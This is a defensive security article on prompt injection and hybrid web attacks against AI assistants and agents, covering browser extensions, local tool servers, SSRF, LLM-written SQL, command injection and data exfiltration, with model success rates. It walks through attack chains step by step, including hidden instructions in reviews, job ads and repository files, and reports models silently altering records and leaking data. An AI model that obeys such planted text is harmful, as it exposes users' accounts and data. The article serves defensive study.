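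People can move data between tabs in the same way, but they rarely do so on a web page's instructions. University of Washington researchers studied seven agentic browsers, whose assistants can act on pages, and found that the browsers varied in how closely they followed the same-origin policy.

These assistants usually have all three parts of the lethal trifecta. Many agentic browsers are also weeks or months behind on security patches for Chromium, the open-source software that they and Chrome are built on, according to Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026). An attacker could therefore combine an injected prompt with an old browser flaw to take over the whole browser. Anyone choosing such a browser should check how quickly it adopts Chromium's updates.

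### ShadowPrompt: an old CAPTCHA and a trusted subdomain

Anthropic's Chrome extension puts Claude in a side panel, where it can read pages, click and type. In March 2026 the security company Koi disclosed ShadowPrompt, an attack that let any website give Claude instructions as if they came from the user, who only had to visit the site.

The extension accepted messages containing a prompt for Claude to run, a feature meant for its introductory demo. It accepted these messages from claude.ai and every subdomain, so an attacker needed to run a script on only one of these sites.

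One subdomain hosted a third-party CAPTCHA from Arkose Labs. Koi's researcher noticed a version number in its address, tried lower numbers, and found an old version that was still online and had an XSS flaw. Browsers let pages from different origins send each other messages, and the receiving script should check the sender. The old CAPTCHA didn't, and it inserted text from the message into its page as HTML.

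The attack joined these weaknesses in four steps:

1. The victim opened the attacker's page, which loaded the old CAPTCHA in an invisible frame.
2. The page sent the frame a message that replaced the CAPTCHA's display text with HTML containing a script.
3. The CAPTCHA displayed the HTML, and the script ran with the subdomain's origin.
4. The script sent a prompt to the extension, which passed it to Claude as the user's own request.

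In Koi's demonstration, the attacker obtained a token that gave lasting access to the victim's Gmail, Google Drive and contacts.

Koi reported the attack on 26 December 2025. Anthropic fixed the extension on 15 January 2026, in version 1.0.41 according to The Hacker News, by accepting messages only from the exact origin of claude.ai. It closed the report on 27 January but reopened it two days later because people with older versions were still exposed. Arkose Labs fixed the CAPTCHA on 19 February, which protected those users too. The CAPTCHA fix alone would not have been enough, since an XSS flaw on any other subdomain would have exposed old versions again.

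Developers can avoid this by trusting only exact origins and keeping third-party code on a separate domain. They should also delete old versions of hosted files. A CSP that prevented the CAPTCHA from loading in frames on unknown sites would have blocked the first step.

### Other extensions on the trusted page

An exact origin check identifies the page that sent a message, but not who wrote the script running there. Browser extensions can add scripts to a page, and those scripts can run with the page's origin. LayerX used this against Claude's extension in April 2026, in an attack known as ClaudeBleed. Its test extension needed no special permissions, only a declaration that it ran on claude.ai. The extension could send Claude any prompt, and LayerX used it to make Claude share a private file from Google Drive and take source code from a private GitHub project.

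Anthropic's first fix, version 1.0.70, came out on 6 May. It showed approval requests in Claude's side panel, where other extensions can't click them. But the extension's optional "Act without asking" mode skipped approval, and LayerX found a way to open a second panel that behaved as if that mode were on, even if the user had never chosen it. Later that month, Anthropic stopped outside scripts from supplying their own prompts and limited them to nine fixed tasks.

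Manifold Security then found that a script could still start those tasks with a simulated click. The extension waited for a click on a particular element of the claude.ai page, then loaded the task named in that element (The Hacker News, 2026). Browsers mark each click to show whether a person or a script made it, but the extension didn't check the mark, so another extension could create the element and click it. Three of the tasks read the user's Gmail, latest Google Doc or calendar.

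The simulated click started a task but did not approve it. In the default mode at the time, the user still had to click an approval box before Claude read anything. In "Act without asking" mode, the task ran immediately. Manifold rated the flaw 7.7 out of 10 in the first case and 9.6 in the second.

The attacker couldn't choose the wording of a task, so this attack is much weaker than ClaudeBleed. But an attacker who had already sent the victim a hostile email could perhaps use the simulated click to start the Gmail task and make Claude read that email, which would deliver an ordinary indirect injection. Manifold is not reported to have tested this.

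Manifold reported the flaw on 21 May 2026. Anthropic closed the report because it was already tracking the underlying problem under ClaudeBleed. On 7 July, Manifold found the same code in version 1.0.80, and The Hacker News confirmed this by unpacking the extension. There was no patch as of 14 July. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* reports the researchers' complaint that Anthropic had changed what callers could request without changing who could make requests.

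Anthropic has not said publicly whether it has fixed the flaw since then. Its August announcement of the extension's full release, *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, does not mention it. The approval step has changed, however. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, the side panel on most paid plans now defaults to "Automatically approve", in which a classifier checks each action, including whether it matches the user's request, and stops those that look unsafe. If a simulated click can still start a task that reads the user's mail, the classifier might allow it because reading mail would match the request. Users can switch to "Manually approve" and remove extensions that don't need access to claude.ai.

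Manifold proposed a one-line check that rejects simulated clicks. This would stop the demonstrated attack, but an extension that can change the page could place the element where the user is about to click, and the browser would mark that click as real. Starting tasks only from the assistant's own panel would be safer. LayerX suggests having the page sign its requests, but a hostile script on the page might be able to use the same signing code, just as an XSS script can read a CSRF token.

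### From an extension to the operating system

Other browser assistants share this weakness with Claude's extension. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants* (2026) describes tests in which Forever Security, an endpoint security company, used one extension against Chrome, Edge, Perplexity's Comet, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome. In each, a privileged part of the browser or extension acted on commands from a trusted web page. The test extension injected code into that page, using two permissions common in ad blockers and similar tools.

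The results depended on what each assistant could do. In Comet, the test extension could control the agent and read files on the computer. In Chrome, it could read files and switch on the camera and microphone. Google fixed the Chrome flaw (CVE-2026-0628) in version 143.0.7499.192 in January 2026, and Microsoft fixed the Edge flaw (CVE-2026-55945) in version 150.0.4078.48 in July. The other three findings have no CVE numbers, and the only source for them is Forever Security's own account.

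In November, *ThisBash Escape*, by Gal Weizman of Forever Security, described how an extension could go further and run code outside the browser. Dispatch lets people send tasks from a phone to Claude Desktop, an agent that can run commands on their computer. Dispatch also accepted tasks from an ordinary logged-in session on claude.ai, although the site had no link to it. An extension on that site could therefore send tasks to the desktop agent as the user.

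In the test, the extension prompted Claude to install an unfamiliar software package. When Claude hesitated, a follow-up message reassured it. Claude's approval requests appeared on the same web page, so the script clicked every "Allow" button. The package then opened the Calculator app, a harmless demonstration that it could run code.

Weizman says the extension could also reach a second computer, such as a work laptop logged in to the same personal Claude account. The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026) notes that the researchers described this case but didn't demonstrate it. The researchers say Anthropic told them it would retire Dispatch, aiming for the end of October. On 6 November, Dispatch was closed to new users, but some existing users still had it and the flaw could still be exploited. The researchers believe Claude Code Remote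 Control and Claude Cowork sessions allow the same attack, but they have not yet published a test.

A login to a website is therefore weak evidence that the user wants a command to run on their computer. The desktop program should ask for approval in its own window, where a browser extension can't click the button. This is inconvenient for someone sending a task from a phone, so the phone app could approve those tasks instead, using a key stored on the phone that the website can't use.

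### Web pages that reach local tools

A program that accepts connections only from its own computer may still be exposed to outsiders, though developers often assume it is safe. The user's browser runs on that computer too, and any page it opens may be able to send requests to local programs. As with CSRF, the attack can succeed even if the page can't read the reply.

MCP Inspector had a flaw that could let a hostile web page run code on a developer's machine. Developers use the Inspector to test tool servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents to tools. It has a browser page and a proxy, a local program that runs commands to start tool servers. GitLab's *CVE-2025-49596* (2025) explains that the proxy did not check who was making a request. Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-25442 · Unknown · Mcp Inspector* (2025) adds that an attacker could combine CSRF with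 "0.0.0.0 Day", a browser flaw that let public web pages reach local programs through the address 0.0.0.0.

Tenable, whose researchers found the flaw, reported that people downloaded the tool more than 38,000 times a week. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the flaw's severity as 9.4 out of 10 (*CVE-2025-49596*, 2025). Version 0.14.1 fixed it in June 2025.

OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines, leaked its access token. The user controls it through a web page that connects to a local program, the gateway. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) describes how the control page accepted the gateway's address from a link, connected to it automatically and sent the stored token. A crafted link could therefore send the token to an attacker's server. With the token, the attacker could connect to the real gateway, change the sandbox settings and the rules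 on tools, and run commands. The attack worked even if the gateway accepted only local connections, because the victim's browser made the connection. Versions from 2026.1.29 onwards contain a fix.

Neither attack required prompt injection, so neither is strictly a hybrid attack, and prompt-injection defences would not have stopped them. An agent still makes such flaws more dangerous, because it already has permission to use the user's files and accounts.

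A local agent or tool server needs several checks:

- **A secret for every connection.** The server should create a long random token and refuse any request without it. The control page should send the token only to a fixed address, or to one the user has confirmed.
- **An origin check.** The server should reject requests from unknown web pages. This includes WebSockets, two-way connections that the same-origin policy does not restrict.
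- **A check on the host name.** An attacker can make their own domain name point to the victim's computer, so that the browser treats the local server as part of the attacker's site. The request still contains the attacker's domain name, so the server can reject it.
- **Separate approval for weaker settings.** A token that lets someone use the agent should not also let them turn off its sandbox.

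### Limiting which sites an agent may use

The controls above stop outsiders from giving an agent orders directly, but the agent may still follow instructions hidden in a page that the user asked it to read. To limit the harm, Google has tried to restore some of the separation between sites.

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes two lists of origins for each task. The agent can read pages from origins on the first list, and can read and act on pages from origins on the second. If a user asks for a recipe's ingredients to be added to a shopping basket, the recipe site could be on the first list and the shop on the second. If hidden text on the recipe site instructed the agent to open the user's mailbox, a separate component that does not receive the page's text would first have to determine that the mailbox was relevant to the task. The browser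 can also leave out embedded frames from unrelated origins, such as advertisements, so that their text never reaches the model.

Chrome also uses a second model to check each proposed action. This model sees a description of the action but not the web page itself, and it rejects actions that don't serve the user's goal. Ordinary code restricts model-generated URLs to known public ones, for much the same reason that OpenAI checks links.

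Parker acknowledges that the first version tracked only the origins on which the agent can act, so it had no separate limit on reading. Even the full design can't separate data within one origin. To reply to a user's email, the agent must read and write in the mailbox, and a hostile message there could contain instructions to forward other messages. The second model or the user would have to block the forwarding.

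Site limits based on the assistant's task are also reliable only if the task comes from the user. In ShadowPrompt, the attacker wrote the task, so a component that decided which sites were relevant would have based its decision on the attacker's instructions.

| Control | Hostile site using a flawed subdomain | Another extension on the trusted page | Hidden text on a page the agent reads |
|---|---|---|---|
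| Exact origin check | Stops it | No effect | No effect |
| Rejecting simulated clicks | No effect | Stops simulated clicks only | No effect |
| Limiting sites to those the task needs | Little effect, because the attacker sets the task | Little effect, for the same reason | Keeps the agent away from unrelated sites |
| Approval where pages and extensions can't click | Stops the action unless the user approves | Stops the action unless the user approves | Stops the action unless the user approves |

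### Asking before sensitive actions

Chrome's agent asks the user for confirmation before it opens banking or medical sites on a fixed list, and before it signs in with a saved password. It also tries to pause before purchases, messages and other consequential actions, but these pauses are less certain because software has to recognise that an action is consequential. Anthropic's extension asks before it uses financial sites and before some risky actions, such as downloading a file.

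LayerX tested such confirmations in its work on ClaudeBleed. When Claude asked for approval in the conversation, the researchers repeatedly sent a message agreeing, and Claude eventually accepted it, even when it had asked for a more specific answer. Claude still refused to share some company files with outsiders. The researchers then relabeled the page's "Share" button "Request feedback" and told Claude to click it, and Claude shared the file.

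Each approval should apply to one specific action and expire after use. The approval prompt should also show what the action will do. This is difficult for an agent that clicks buttons, because a page can label a button with anything, but an agent that shares a file through the service's API can show the user the exact file and recipient.

Independent tests in 2026 suggest that the limits in released products are incomplete. Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet* reports that Zenity Labs turned five browser assistants, including Gemini in Chrome, against their users at the Black Hat security conference. An email, a calendar invitation or a link under a social media post was enough, and the victim didn't have to click anything. The demonstrations came after Google had announced its design, but they attacked whole products, so they don't show how much each layer helps. Parker gives no success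 rates for the site limits either.

LayerX tested six AI browsers and extensions with a web page that presented the attack as a puzzle game, and got the assistants to reveal passwords. According to TweakTown's *Security researchers trick AI browsers into revealing passwords using BioShock-inspired prompt injection*, only OpenAI fully fixed the problem. LayerX found that Anthropic's patch failed, and Perplexity closed the report without acting on it. LayerX recommends that assistants ask before using an account the user is already logged in to. In Anthropic's tests of its latest safeguards, attacks very rarely succeeded, but the tests covered instructions hidden in web content, not requests forged to look like the user's.

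Users and companies can also limit what a compromised assistant can reach. Anthropic advises running its extension in a separate browser profile that has no access to sensitive accounts, and administrators can restrict Claude to approved sites. A separate profile has its own cookies, so the assistant isn't logged in to the user's bank. It also has its own extensions, so installing only the assistant's extension there removes the route that ClaudeBleed used. Switching between profiles is a nuisance for tasks that need both. A separate profile also doesn't restrict a desktop agent, which may be able to read the files of every profile on the computer.

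## Restricting the tools and back-end systems a model can reach

An assistant that runs on a company's server acts through tools rather than a browser. The application gives the model a description of each tool and its parameters. To use a tool, the model writes the tool's name and a value for each parameter. The application's code then runs the tool and adds the result to the prompt.

The danger arises when the code runs the function with a value that the model may have copied from an attacker's message. The database or internal service usually trusts that value because it comes from the company's own application. The right control depends on whether the value is a web address, a database query, a command or a record ID.

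### TicketOracle: reaching an internal service through a chatbot

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian built TicketOracle, a deliberately vulnerable concert site, to measure how readily models pass an attacker's URL to a tool. The site's assistant has one tool, which fetches any URL the model gives it. The same machine runs an administration service that can list, create and delete users. The service accepts connections only from that machine, so outsiders can't contact it directly. The assistant's tool can, so an attacker who gets the model to request the service's URL has carried out SSRF, using the model as a confused deputy.

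The simulated attacker could only use the chat and post reviews, and had to guess the administration addresses from common naming habits. Four attacks went directly through the chat:

- **Port probing:** the assistant tries a port on its own machine, and its answer shows whether a program is listening there.
- **Data leak:** the assistant fetches the list of users and repeats their personal details.
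- **Unauthorised change:** the assistant opens an address that deletes a user or event.
- **Blind change:** the assistant opens a similar address that returns an empty response, so only a log shows that the change happened.

In the fifth attack, the attacker hid the instructions in a concert review. They took effect when another user asked what people thought of the concert.

The researchers tried each attack ten times on seven models, in the versions available in April 2026. The table gives the number of successes out of ten:

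| Model | Port probing | Data leak | Unauthorised change | Blind change | Planted review | Planted review, stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
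| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The differences between models are large, but the rates are approximate. All ten trials of an attack took place in one conversation, so earlier answers could influence later ones. Claude's refusals to probe a port, for example, shrank from long explanations to almost a single word. Ten failed attempts don't prove that a model is safe, and newer models may behave differently.

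The models' refusals didn't match how harmful the actions were. Gemini never probed a port, which would have revealed very little, but it made the unauthorised change every time. It refused every blind change, even though that would have had the same effect on the data. A model that resisted an attack by one route could also still be vulnerable by another. GPT-oss never leaked the user list through the chat, but it followed the instructions in the planted review five times.

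The stricter prompt listed the permitted addresses and told the model to refuse all others. It blocked every direct attack on every model. Successful attacks through the planted review fell from five to none on GPT-oss but rose from six to ten on Llama. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian conclude that the stricter prompt amplified the attack on Llama. But they had also added a false claim to the review, saying that the site had extended the list to include the administration service. That claim alone might explain the increase. Either way, Llama fetched an address that its instructions did not permit.

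The paper is inconsistent about what the list was. It mostly describes the list as an instruction to the model, but one passage describes it as a filter that catches bad addresses before the model can act on them. The results fit an instruction, because a working filter in the code would have blocked the administration address regardless of what Llama had read.

### Letting the application build the address

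TicketOracle's assistant did not need a tool that could fetch any URL. It could have supplied only a concert name, and the application could have checked that name against its list of events and built the URL itself. None of the five attacks could then have supplied the administration service's URL. The check matters even for a short name, because a value containing slashes or dots might change which page the URL points to.

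The administration service should have required a login, since being on the same machine doesn't show that a request is legitimate. It also let a simple page request delete a user. The assistant's tool could only fetch pages, so requiring POST for changes would have stopped both attacks that altered data, but not the data leak.

Some tools have to accept addresses nobody can list in advance. Snyk's *Prompt Injection Meets MCP* (2025) describes markdownify-mcp, a tool server that converts web pages and files to markdown. The server fetched any address, including internal ones, and read any file its process could open. In a demonstration, hidden text on a web page made an agent use this server to read a system file and a separate fetching tool to send the file to the researchers. The agent didn't ask the user to approve either call. The project accepted Snyk's fixes in May 2025.

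A general fetching tool should accept only web addresses, look up the host name's IP address, and refuse the request if that address belongs to the machine itself or to an internal network. It should then connect to the IP address it checked, because an attacker who controls the domain can point the domain to a different address after the check. The tool should repeat these steps for every redirect. These rules protect internal services, but they don't stop the tool from sending private data to a public site.

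### When the model writes the database query

Many chatbots answer questions about a company's data by having the model write an SQL query. Pedro, Carreira and colleagues tested this on a job-advertisement site in *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* (2023; published under a new title at the 2025 International Conference on Software Engineering). They used LangChain, a toolkit that prompts the model for a query, runs it, and returns the results to the model, which writes the answer.

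With LangChain's standard prompt, GPT-3.5 deleted a table, changed a user's phone number and listed everyone's details in all 30 runs of each test. The researchers then added rules to the prompt, including a ban on queries that change data. The model refused a plain request to delete a table, but complied when the message included a fake record showing that it had already deleted the table.

Another rule gave the model the current user's ID and forbade queries about anyone else. When the user asked for another person's email address, the model wrote a query that required the ID to match both people at once, which returned nothing. When the user claimed to be the other person, the model dropped the restriction.

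The most serious attack didn't require the attacker to use the chatbot. The researchers put instructions in a job advertisement and had another user ask about the jobs on offer. The model replaced a third person's email address with the attacker's, which could be enough to take over that person's account, and then answered the question without mentioning the change. This worked on GPT-3.5 in a version of the chatbot that could run several queries per question, but it failed on GPT-4. PaLM 2 and Llama 2 changed the address but either mentioned it in the answer or kept repeating the change.

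Those models are old, and Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian could not reproduce similar techniques on the newer models they tested, although they did not try to refine the techniques. The design problem is the same with any model. Prepared statements (parameterised queries) don't help if the model writes the whole command, because there is no fixed part to protect.

The developer can restore the fixed part by writing a set of queries in advance. The model might choose a query for jobs in a given city and supply only the city, which the prepared statement treats as a value. This suits a chatbot with predictable questions. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025) objects that developers would have to predict all the data that future tasks will need. It proposes controlling which data can reach the agent, with this rule for every query:

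∀o ∈ Q(D), ∀v ∈ D: (v ⇝ o) ⇒ ¬Unsanitized(v)

Here Q(D) is the result of query Q on database D, o is a row of that result, and v ⇝ o means that the stored value v contributed to the row. Under this rule, a query may not return anything derived from unsanitised text. The rule would have kept the planted job advertisement away from the model. It would also hold back every legitimate advertisement until some process had sanitised it, and no known process reliably removes instructions from ordinary prose.

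### Enforcing read-only access in the database

If a chatbot does need to write its own queries, the database has to limit what those queries can do. Pedro and colleagues tested four defences on an online bookshop with about two million reviews:

| Attack | Read-only database role | Rewriting each query to cover only the user's rows | Loading the user's own data in advance | Second model checking the results |
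|---|---|---|---|---|
| User deletes or changes data | Stops it | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| User reads other people's data | No effect | Stops it | Stops it | No effect |
| Planted text falsifies an answer | No effect | No effect | No effect | Stopped in the tests |
| Planted text changes someone's email address | Stops it | No effect | No effect | Stopped in the tests |

The second model added about 0.4 seconds per question, and an attacker might be able to inject instructions into it too. The other defences added two milliseconds or less. None of them stopped the falsified answer, because the chatbot was only reading a record it was allowed to read.

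A database role is an account with a fixed set of permissions. Several tool servers have offered a "read-only" mode that relied on their own code instead, with poor results:

- The reference MCP server for PostgreSQL ran each query inside a read-only transaction. Datadog Security Labs explains that it also accepted several statements at once, so a query could end the transaction and then write to the database.
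- According to OSV, another server checked only that the text began with SELECT, the SQL keyword for reading, and let further statements follow (CVE-2025-59333).
- AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026) describes a flaw in Amazon's own PostgreSQL server for MCP. Planted content could get a statement past the read-only check and run operating-system commands on the database's machine. Rapid7 adds that this worked in the default read-only mode. Version 1.1.7 fixed it in September 2026.

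The Amazon flaw allowed a full hybrid attack, since the attacker only had to place text where the agent would process it, without logging in. AWS calls a database role with minimal privileges the strongest control because the database enforces the limits whatever SQL it receives. It warns against connecting as a superuser, since superusers bypass the rules on who may read which rows. Supabase similarly recommends a read-only mode, which runs queries as a read-only database user, and advises limiting the connection to one project.

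Even a read-only database role can expose files on the server's disk, because some database functions can read them. After researchers bypassed the query checks in another tool server, Postgres MCP Pro, Forkast advised operators to remove the role's file-reading privileges. The role should also have no access to tables and columns the chatbot never needs, such as password records.

To limit which rows the model can reach, the developer can use the database's row-level security, which applies a condition such as "only this customer's orders" to every query. The application has to set the customer's identity in a way the model's SQL can't change. Some applications store the identity in an ordinary session setting, which a query may be able to overwrite. A separate database login for each user or customer is safer but takes more work to manage.

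Query checks are still useful as a second layer. The application can parse the whole query, require exactly one read statement, accept only listed tables and functions, and limit how long the query runs. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey, recommends validating each query after the model writes it and using read-only execution. The model can also help by declining to write queries that the user's role forbids, which gives the user a clearer answer than a database error. *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (2026) measures this skill but leaves the final decision to deterministic rules.

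### Commands and templates

The command-injection case mentioned earlier involved aws-mcp-server, an independent open-source project that lets an assistant manage Amazon cloud services by running Amazon's command-line program. The server checked that each command began with that program's name and that it didn't directly call certain critical services. Snyk found that the server would also run a second command added to the end.

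Snyk reached the server through a poisoned code repository. One file contained an encoded comment with instructions for the model to add an extra command to every call and hide this from the user. The attack required the developer to refer Cursor, the coding assistant, to that file. When the developer later asked for a list of storage folders, Cursor asked for approval of a command that began exactly as expected. Snyk thought most people would accept it without reading to the end.

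Snyk reported the flaw (CVE-2025-5277) on 8 April 2025, and the maintainer finished fixing it two days later. GCVE (2025) lists versions before 1.3.0 as affected. But updating is not enough to make the server safe. Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) aws-mcp-server AWS CLI Command Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) describes another command injection, in the handling of the list of allowed commands. The maintainer rejected the report in December 2025. Zero Day Initiative published it in April 2026 with no patch available, and its only advice was to restrict use of the product. It is unclear whether anyone has fixed the flaw since.

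Both flaws come from accepting a command as one piece of text. A developer can instead provide a separate tool for each operation, such as listing folders, with a few parameters that the code checks. The code should start the program directly and pass it the values as a list. This avoids the shell, which would interpret a semicolon as the start of a new command. The program can still read a value that begins with a hyphen as an unwanted option, so the code should check for that too. The cloud credentials should allow only the operations these tools provide. These restrictions make the assistant less flexible, and some developers install tools that accept whole commands precisely because they can run any command.

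Template engines fail in a similar way. In one application that Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe, the code passed the model's whole answer to the engine as a template. An attacker could get the model to write template code that ran an operating-system command when the engine evaluated it. Developers can prevent this by writing the template in advance and inserting the model's answer as a value, which the engine displays without evaluating. For XML, the developer should turn off document type definitions and external references in the parser, so that a document from the model can't make the parser open files or addresses.

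### Looking up records as the current user

The shop chatbot gave out strangers' delivery details because it didn't check that an order belonged to the person asking, not because of an injection flaw of this kind. The order numbers had a fixed prefix and six digits, so there were at most a million to try. The chatbot didn't limit the number of requests and would return several orders at once.

Tenable found the same problem in Yuma's Chat AI, a chatbot that several online shops use. Anyone could, without logging in, see a customer's purchases and shipping address by giving an email address or order number. Tenable's advisory lists no known solution.

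Prompt-injection defences won't catch requests that look like ordinary customer service. In Black Lantern Security's *Artificial Foolishness*, a tester failed to get a client's public chatbot to ignore its restrictions. The chatbot then offered to show the first 100 entries in a table, and when the tester accepted, it returned 100 rows of real customer data. The client took the chatbot offline the same day.

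The lookup function should take the user's identity from the login session and search only that user's orders. The model should never supply the identity, since a user can persuade it that they are someone else, as in the job-site experiment. The same rule applies to every tool that reads or changes a record, including tools that call another internal service. If the application contacts that service through one powerful account for all users, the service can't tell them apart, so the application should pass on proof of the user's identity.

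For customers without accounts, the chatbot could send a one-time code to the email address on the order and show the details only after the customer enters it. This extra step will annoy some people who just want to know the delivery date, so the shop could show that without a code and require the code only for the address and contact details. Limiting the number of lookups would slow anyone trying every order number.

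### Rovo: permitted data sent to the wrong place

A permission check answers whether the user may see a record. It doesn't stop an injected instruction from sending that record elsewhere once the assistant has read it. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, published on 5 August 2026, shows this in the Atlassian assistant that the RovoBlast link also attacked. The new attack used a document instead of a link:

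1. The user uploaded a guide to managing tickets, which contained hidden instructions, and asked Rovo to organise their tickets in Jira.
2. Rovo searched Jira and Confluence for relevant material, as the user would expect.
3. Following the hidden instructions, Rovo added the contents of tickets and documents to the attacker's web address and opened it with its page-fetching tool.
4. The attacker read the data in the website's logs. The user saw only suggested changes to their tickets.

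Rovo made the request without asking for approval, and nothing checked whether Rovo had composed the address itself. The request came from Atlassian's side rather than the user's browser, so a CSP would not have stopped it, just as a CSP could not stop Bing's fetch in SearchLeak.

The attack also worked after an administrator had turned off web search for the whole organisation. According to PromptArmor, that setting removed search but left the tool that opens search results available. The Hacker News (2026) notes that only PromptArmor has reported this bypass, and that Atlassian's documentation doesn't make clear whether the setting is supposed to cover addresses the assistant composes. The article also disputes the label "zero-click", because the user still had to give Rovo the poisoned file and ask for something.

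PromptArmor reported the problem on 23 May 2026 and published its findings after more than two months without a substantive reply. Atlassian fixed RovoBlast on 8 July, but The Hacker News could not establish whether that change affected the attack through documents, and found no confirmed fix for that attack as of 8 August.

Customers can reduce the risk by limiting which products and groups can use Rovo. An administrator has to check the result, because blocking Rovo in one Jira product leaves its search and chat available if another Jira product on the same site still allows them.

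### Denying outbound traffic by default

A company that runs its own assistant can control its tools' outgoing requests at the network level. Its servers should refuse every outgoing connection from a tool unless someone has approved the destination. An order-lookup tool, for example, may need to reach only the order database. If the model follows an injected instruction to connect the tool to another address, the servers block the connection.

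Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian advise blocking access to internal networks and administration services unless a tool needs them. Cloud metadata services deserve particular attention because a cloud machine can get its own credentials from them at an internal address. One successful fetch may therefore give an attacker access to much more than the chatbot's data.

The rule only works if it applies at a point the request passes through. A firewall at the edge of the network would not have protected TicketOracle, because the request to the administration service never left the machine. Running the tool in a separate container with its own network would have helped, because the container's "local" address leads only to the container itself.

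The rule also has to cover name lookups. Before a program connects to a site, it looks up the site's IP address through the domain name system, and the query eventually reaches a server that the domain's owner controls. An attacker who owns a domain can therefore receive a short secret as part of a host name, even if the firewall blocks the connection that follows. To prevent this, the company can send all tool traffic through a proxy that checks each host name against the approved list before looking it up.

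Each tool should have its own list of allowed destinations. If all tools share one list, the order lookup tool can reach every destination the email tool needs. Separate lists also make the logs more useful, because a blocked request from a tool that doesn't normally use the internet is a strong sign of an attack. The drawback is mostly maintenance, since a supplier's new address can break a tool until someone approves it.

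A research assistant can't work from a short list of sites. It can leak short secrets through its choice of pages even if the application lets it open only pages that the user named or a search returned, and its search terms can carry data too. It is safer to run web research in a separate process that has no access to company records, receives a question the user has seen, and returns its findings. Rovo combined web research with access to company records, which let it compare internal tickets with outside information in one step. Separating them would make this less convenient for users. Once the findings enter a conversation that contains private data, the application should withhold the web tools for the rest of that conversation.

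## Isolating code and pages that the model generates

Checking a tool's parameters works when the developer wrote the code that uses them. But many assistants also write their own programs, such as a web page with an interactive chart or a script that analyses a spreadsheet. No list of permitted values can cover a whole program, so the application has to run the program where it can do little harm.

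A generated web page should run in a restricted frame on a separate domain, and other generated code should run on an isolated machine. One product may need both kinds of isolation. For example, Willison notes that Claude's first analysis tool, released in October 2024, ran JavaScript in the user's browser, while a later one runs commands and Python in a container on a server.

### What the frame and the machine prevent

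A developer restricts a frame by adding a `sandbox` attribute. According to *The iframe element* in WHATWG's HTML standard, the browser then disables scripts and forms and gives the content an "opaque" origin, which matches no other origin. web.dev's *Play safely in sandboxed IFrames* explains that the developer can turn individual permissions back on. An interactive chart, for example, needs scripts but seldom much else.

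The separate domain adds a second layer of protection in case the frame's settings are wrong or someone opens the generated page in its own tab, where the frame's attribute no longer applies. In Google's (2023) example, an application at example.com serves untrusted content from exampleusercontent.com. But Góra and Guðmundsson (2025) point out in *Securely Rendering Untrusted Web Content* that if all generated pages share one domain, they can attack each other through shared storage. Their design gives each page its own subdomain under a domain on the Public Suffix List, which browsers use to recognise domains whose subdomains belong to different owners and must not share cookies. assistant-ui's *Safe Content Frame* offers a version of this design for chat interfaces.

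The isolated machine can be a container or a virtual machine (VM). Containers normally share their host's kernel, the core of the operating system, while a VM has its own. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes both. Claude.ai runs code in a container hardened with gVisor, software that separates the code from the host's kernel, and keeps the files only for the session. Claude Cowork, which runs on the user's computer, runs code in a VM that can access only the folder the user selected and Claude's settings folder.

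| Container | What it prevents | What it doesn't prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted frame on a separate domain | Reading the application's cookies, storage or conversation | Sending out data in the generated page, or showing a false login form |
| Isolated machine | Reading other files on the host or other customers' data | Sending out, changing or deleting the files it received |

For example, a user might upload a payroll spreadsheet that contains hidden instructions and ask for a chart. The generated page needs the salaries to draw the chart. If the page can also load an image from an outside server, it can leak the salaries through the image request, even while confined to its frame.

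### Frame permissions that cancel each other

Open WebUI, a self-hosted chat interface, has repeatedly had to fix frames that combined the same two sandbox permissions. One allowed scripts, and the other, `allow-same-origin`, let the content keep its origin instead of getting an opaque one. Because the content came from Open WebUI's own origin, a script in the frame could read the parent page and the session token in local storage. It could also remove the frame's sandbox attribute.

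| Where the frame was | How a hostile page could get there | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|
| HTML view of a chat (CVE-2026-45303) | Instructions in an uploaded file, or a shared chat | 0.6.5 |
| Content embedded in an answer (CVE-2026-26193) | Edited chat history, shared by link | 0.6.44 |
| Preview of a file on a terminal server (CVE-2026-70486) | A file on a server that attacker and victim could both use | 0.11.0 |
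| Preview of a program on a terminal server (CVE-2026-87995) | A page served from such a server | 0.11.1 |

The first of these flaws required a user to display the hostile page, and OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2704* (2026) describes exploitation as very unlikely. Tenable's *CVE-2026-26193* reports that the second frame ignored the setting that should have denied it the same-origin permission.

The flaw in file previews allowed a hybrid attack that needed no click. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3641* (2026) explains that the assistant could open a preview automatically, so injected text could lead to an account takeover by making the assistant write and display a hostile file. If the victim was an administrator, the attacker could also run code on the server. Installations without a terminal server (the default setup) were not affected. Version 0.11.0 fixed this preview but not the one for programs, according to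 SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-87995*.

Biome's *noUnsafeIframeSandbox (HTML)* describes a code-checker rule that reports any frame with both permissions. Some of its warnings will be false alarms, because the pair is much less dangerous when the content comes from another origin. For example, web.dev uses both permissions for a Twitter widget, which keeps Twitter's origin and so can't read the page around it. If Open WebUI had served its previews from a separate domain, giving them both permissions would not have exposed the session token.

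### CVE-2025-26210: a script on a separate domain

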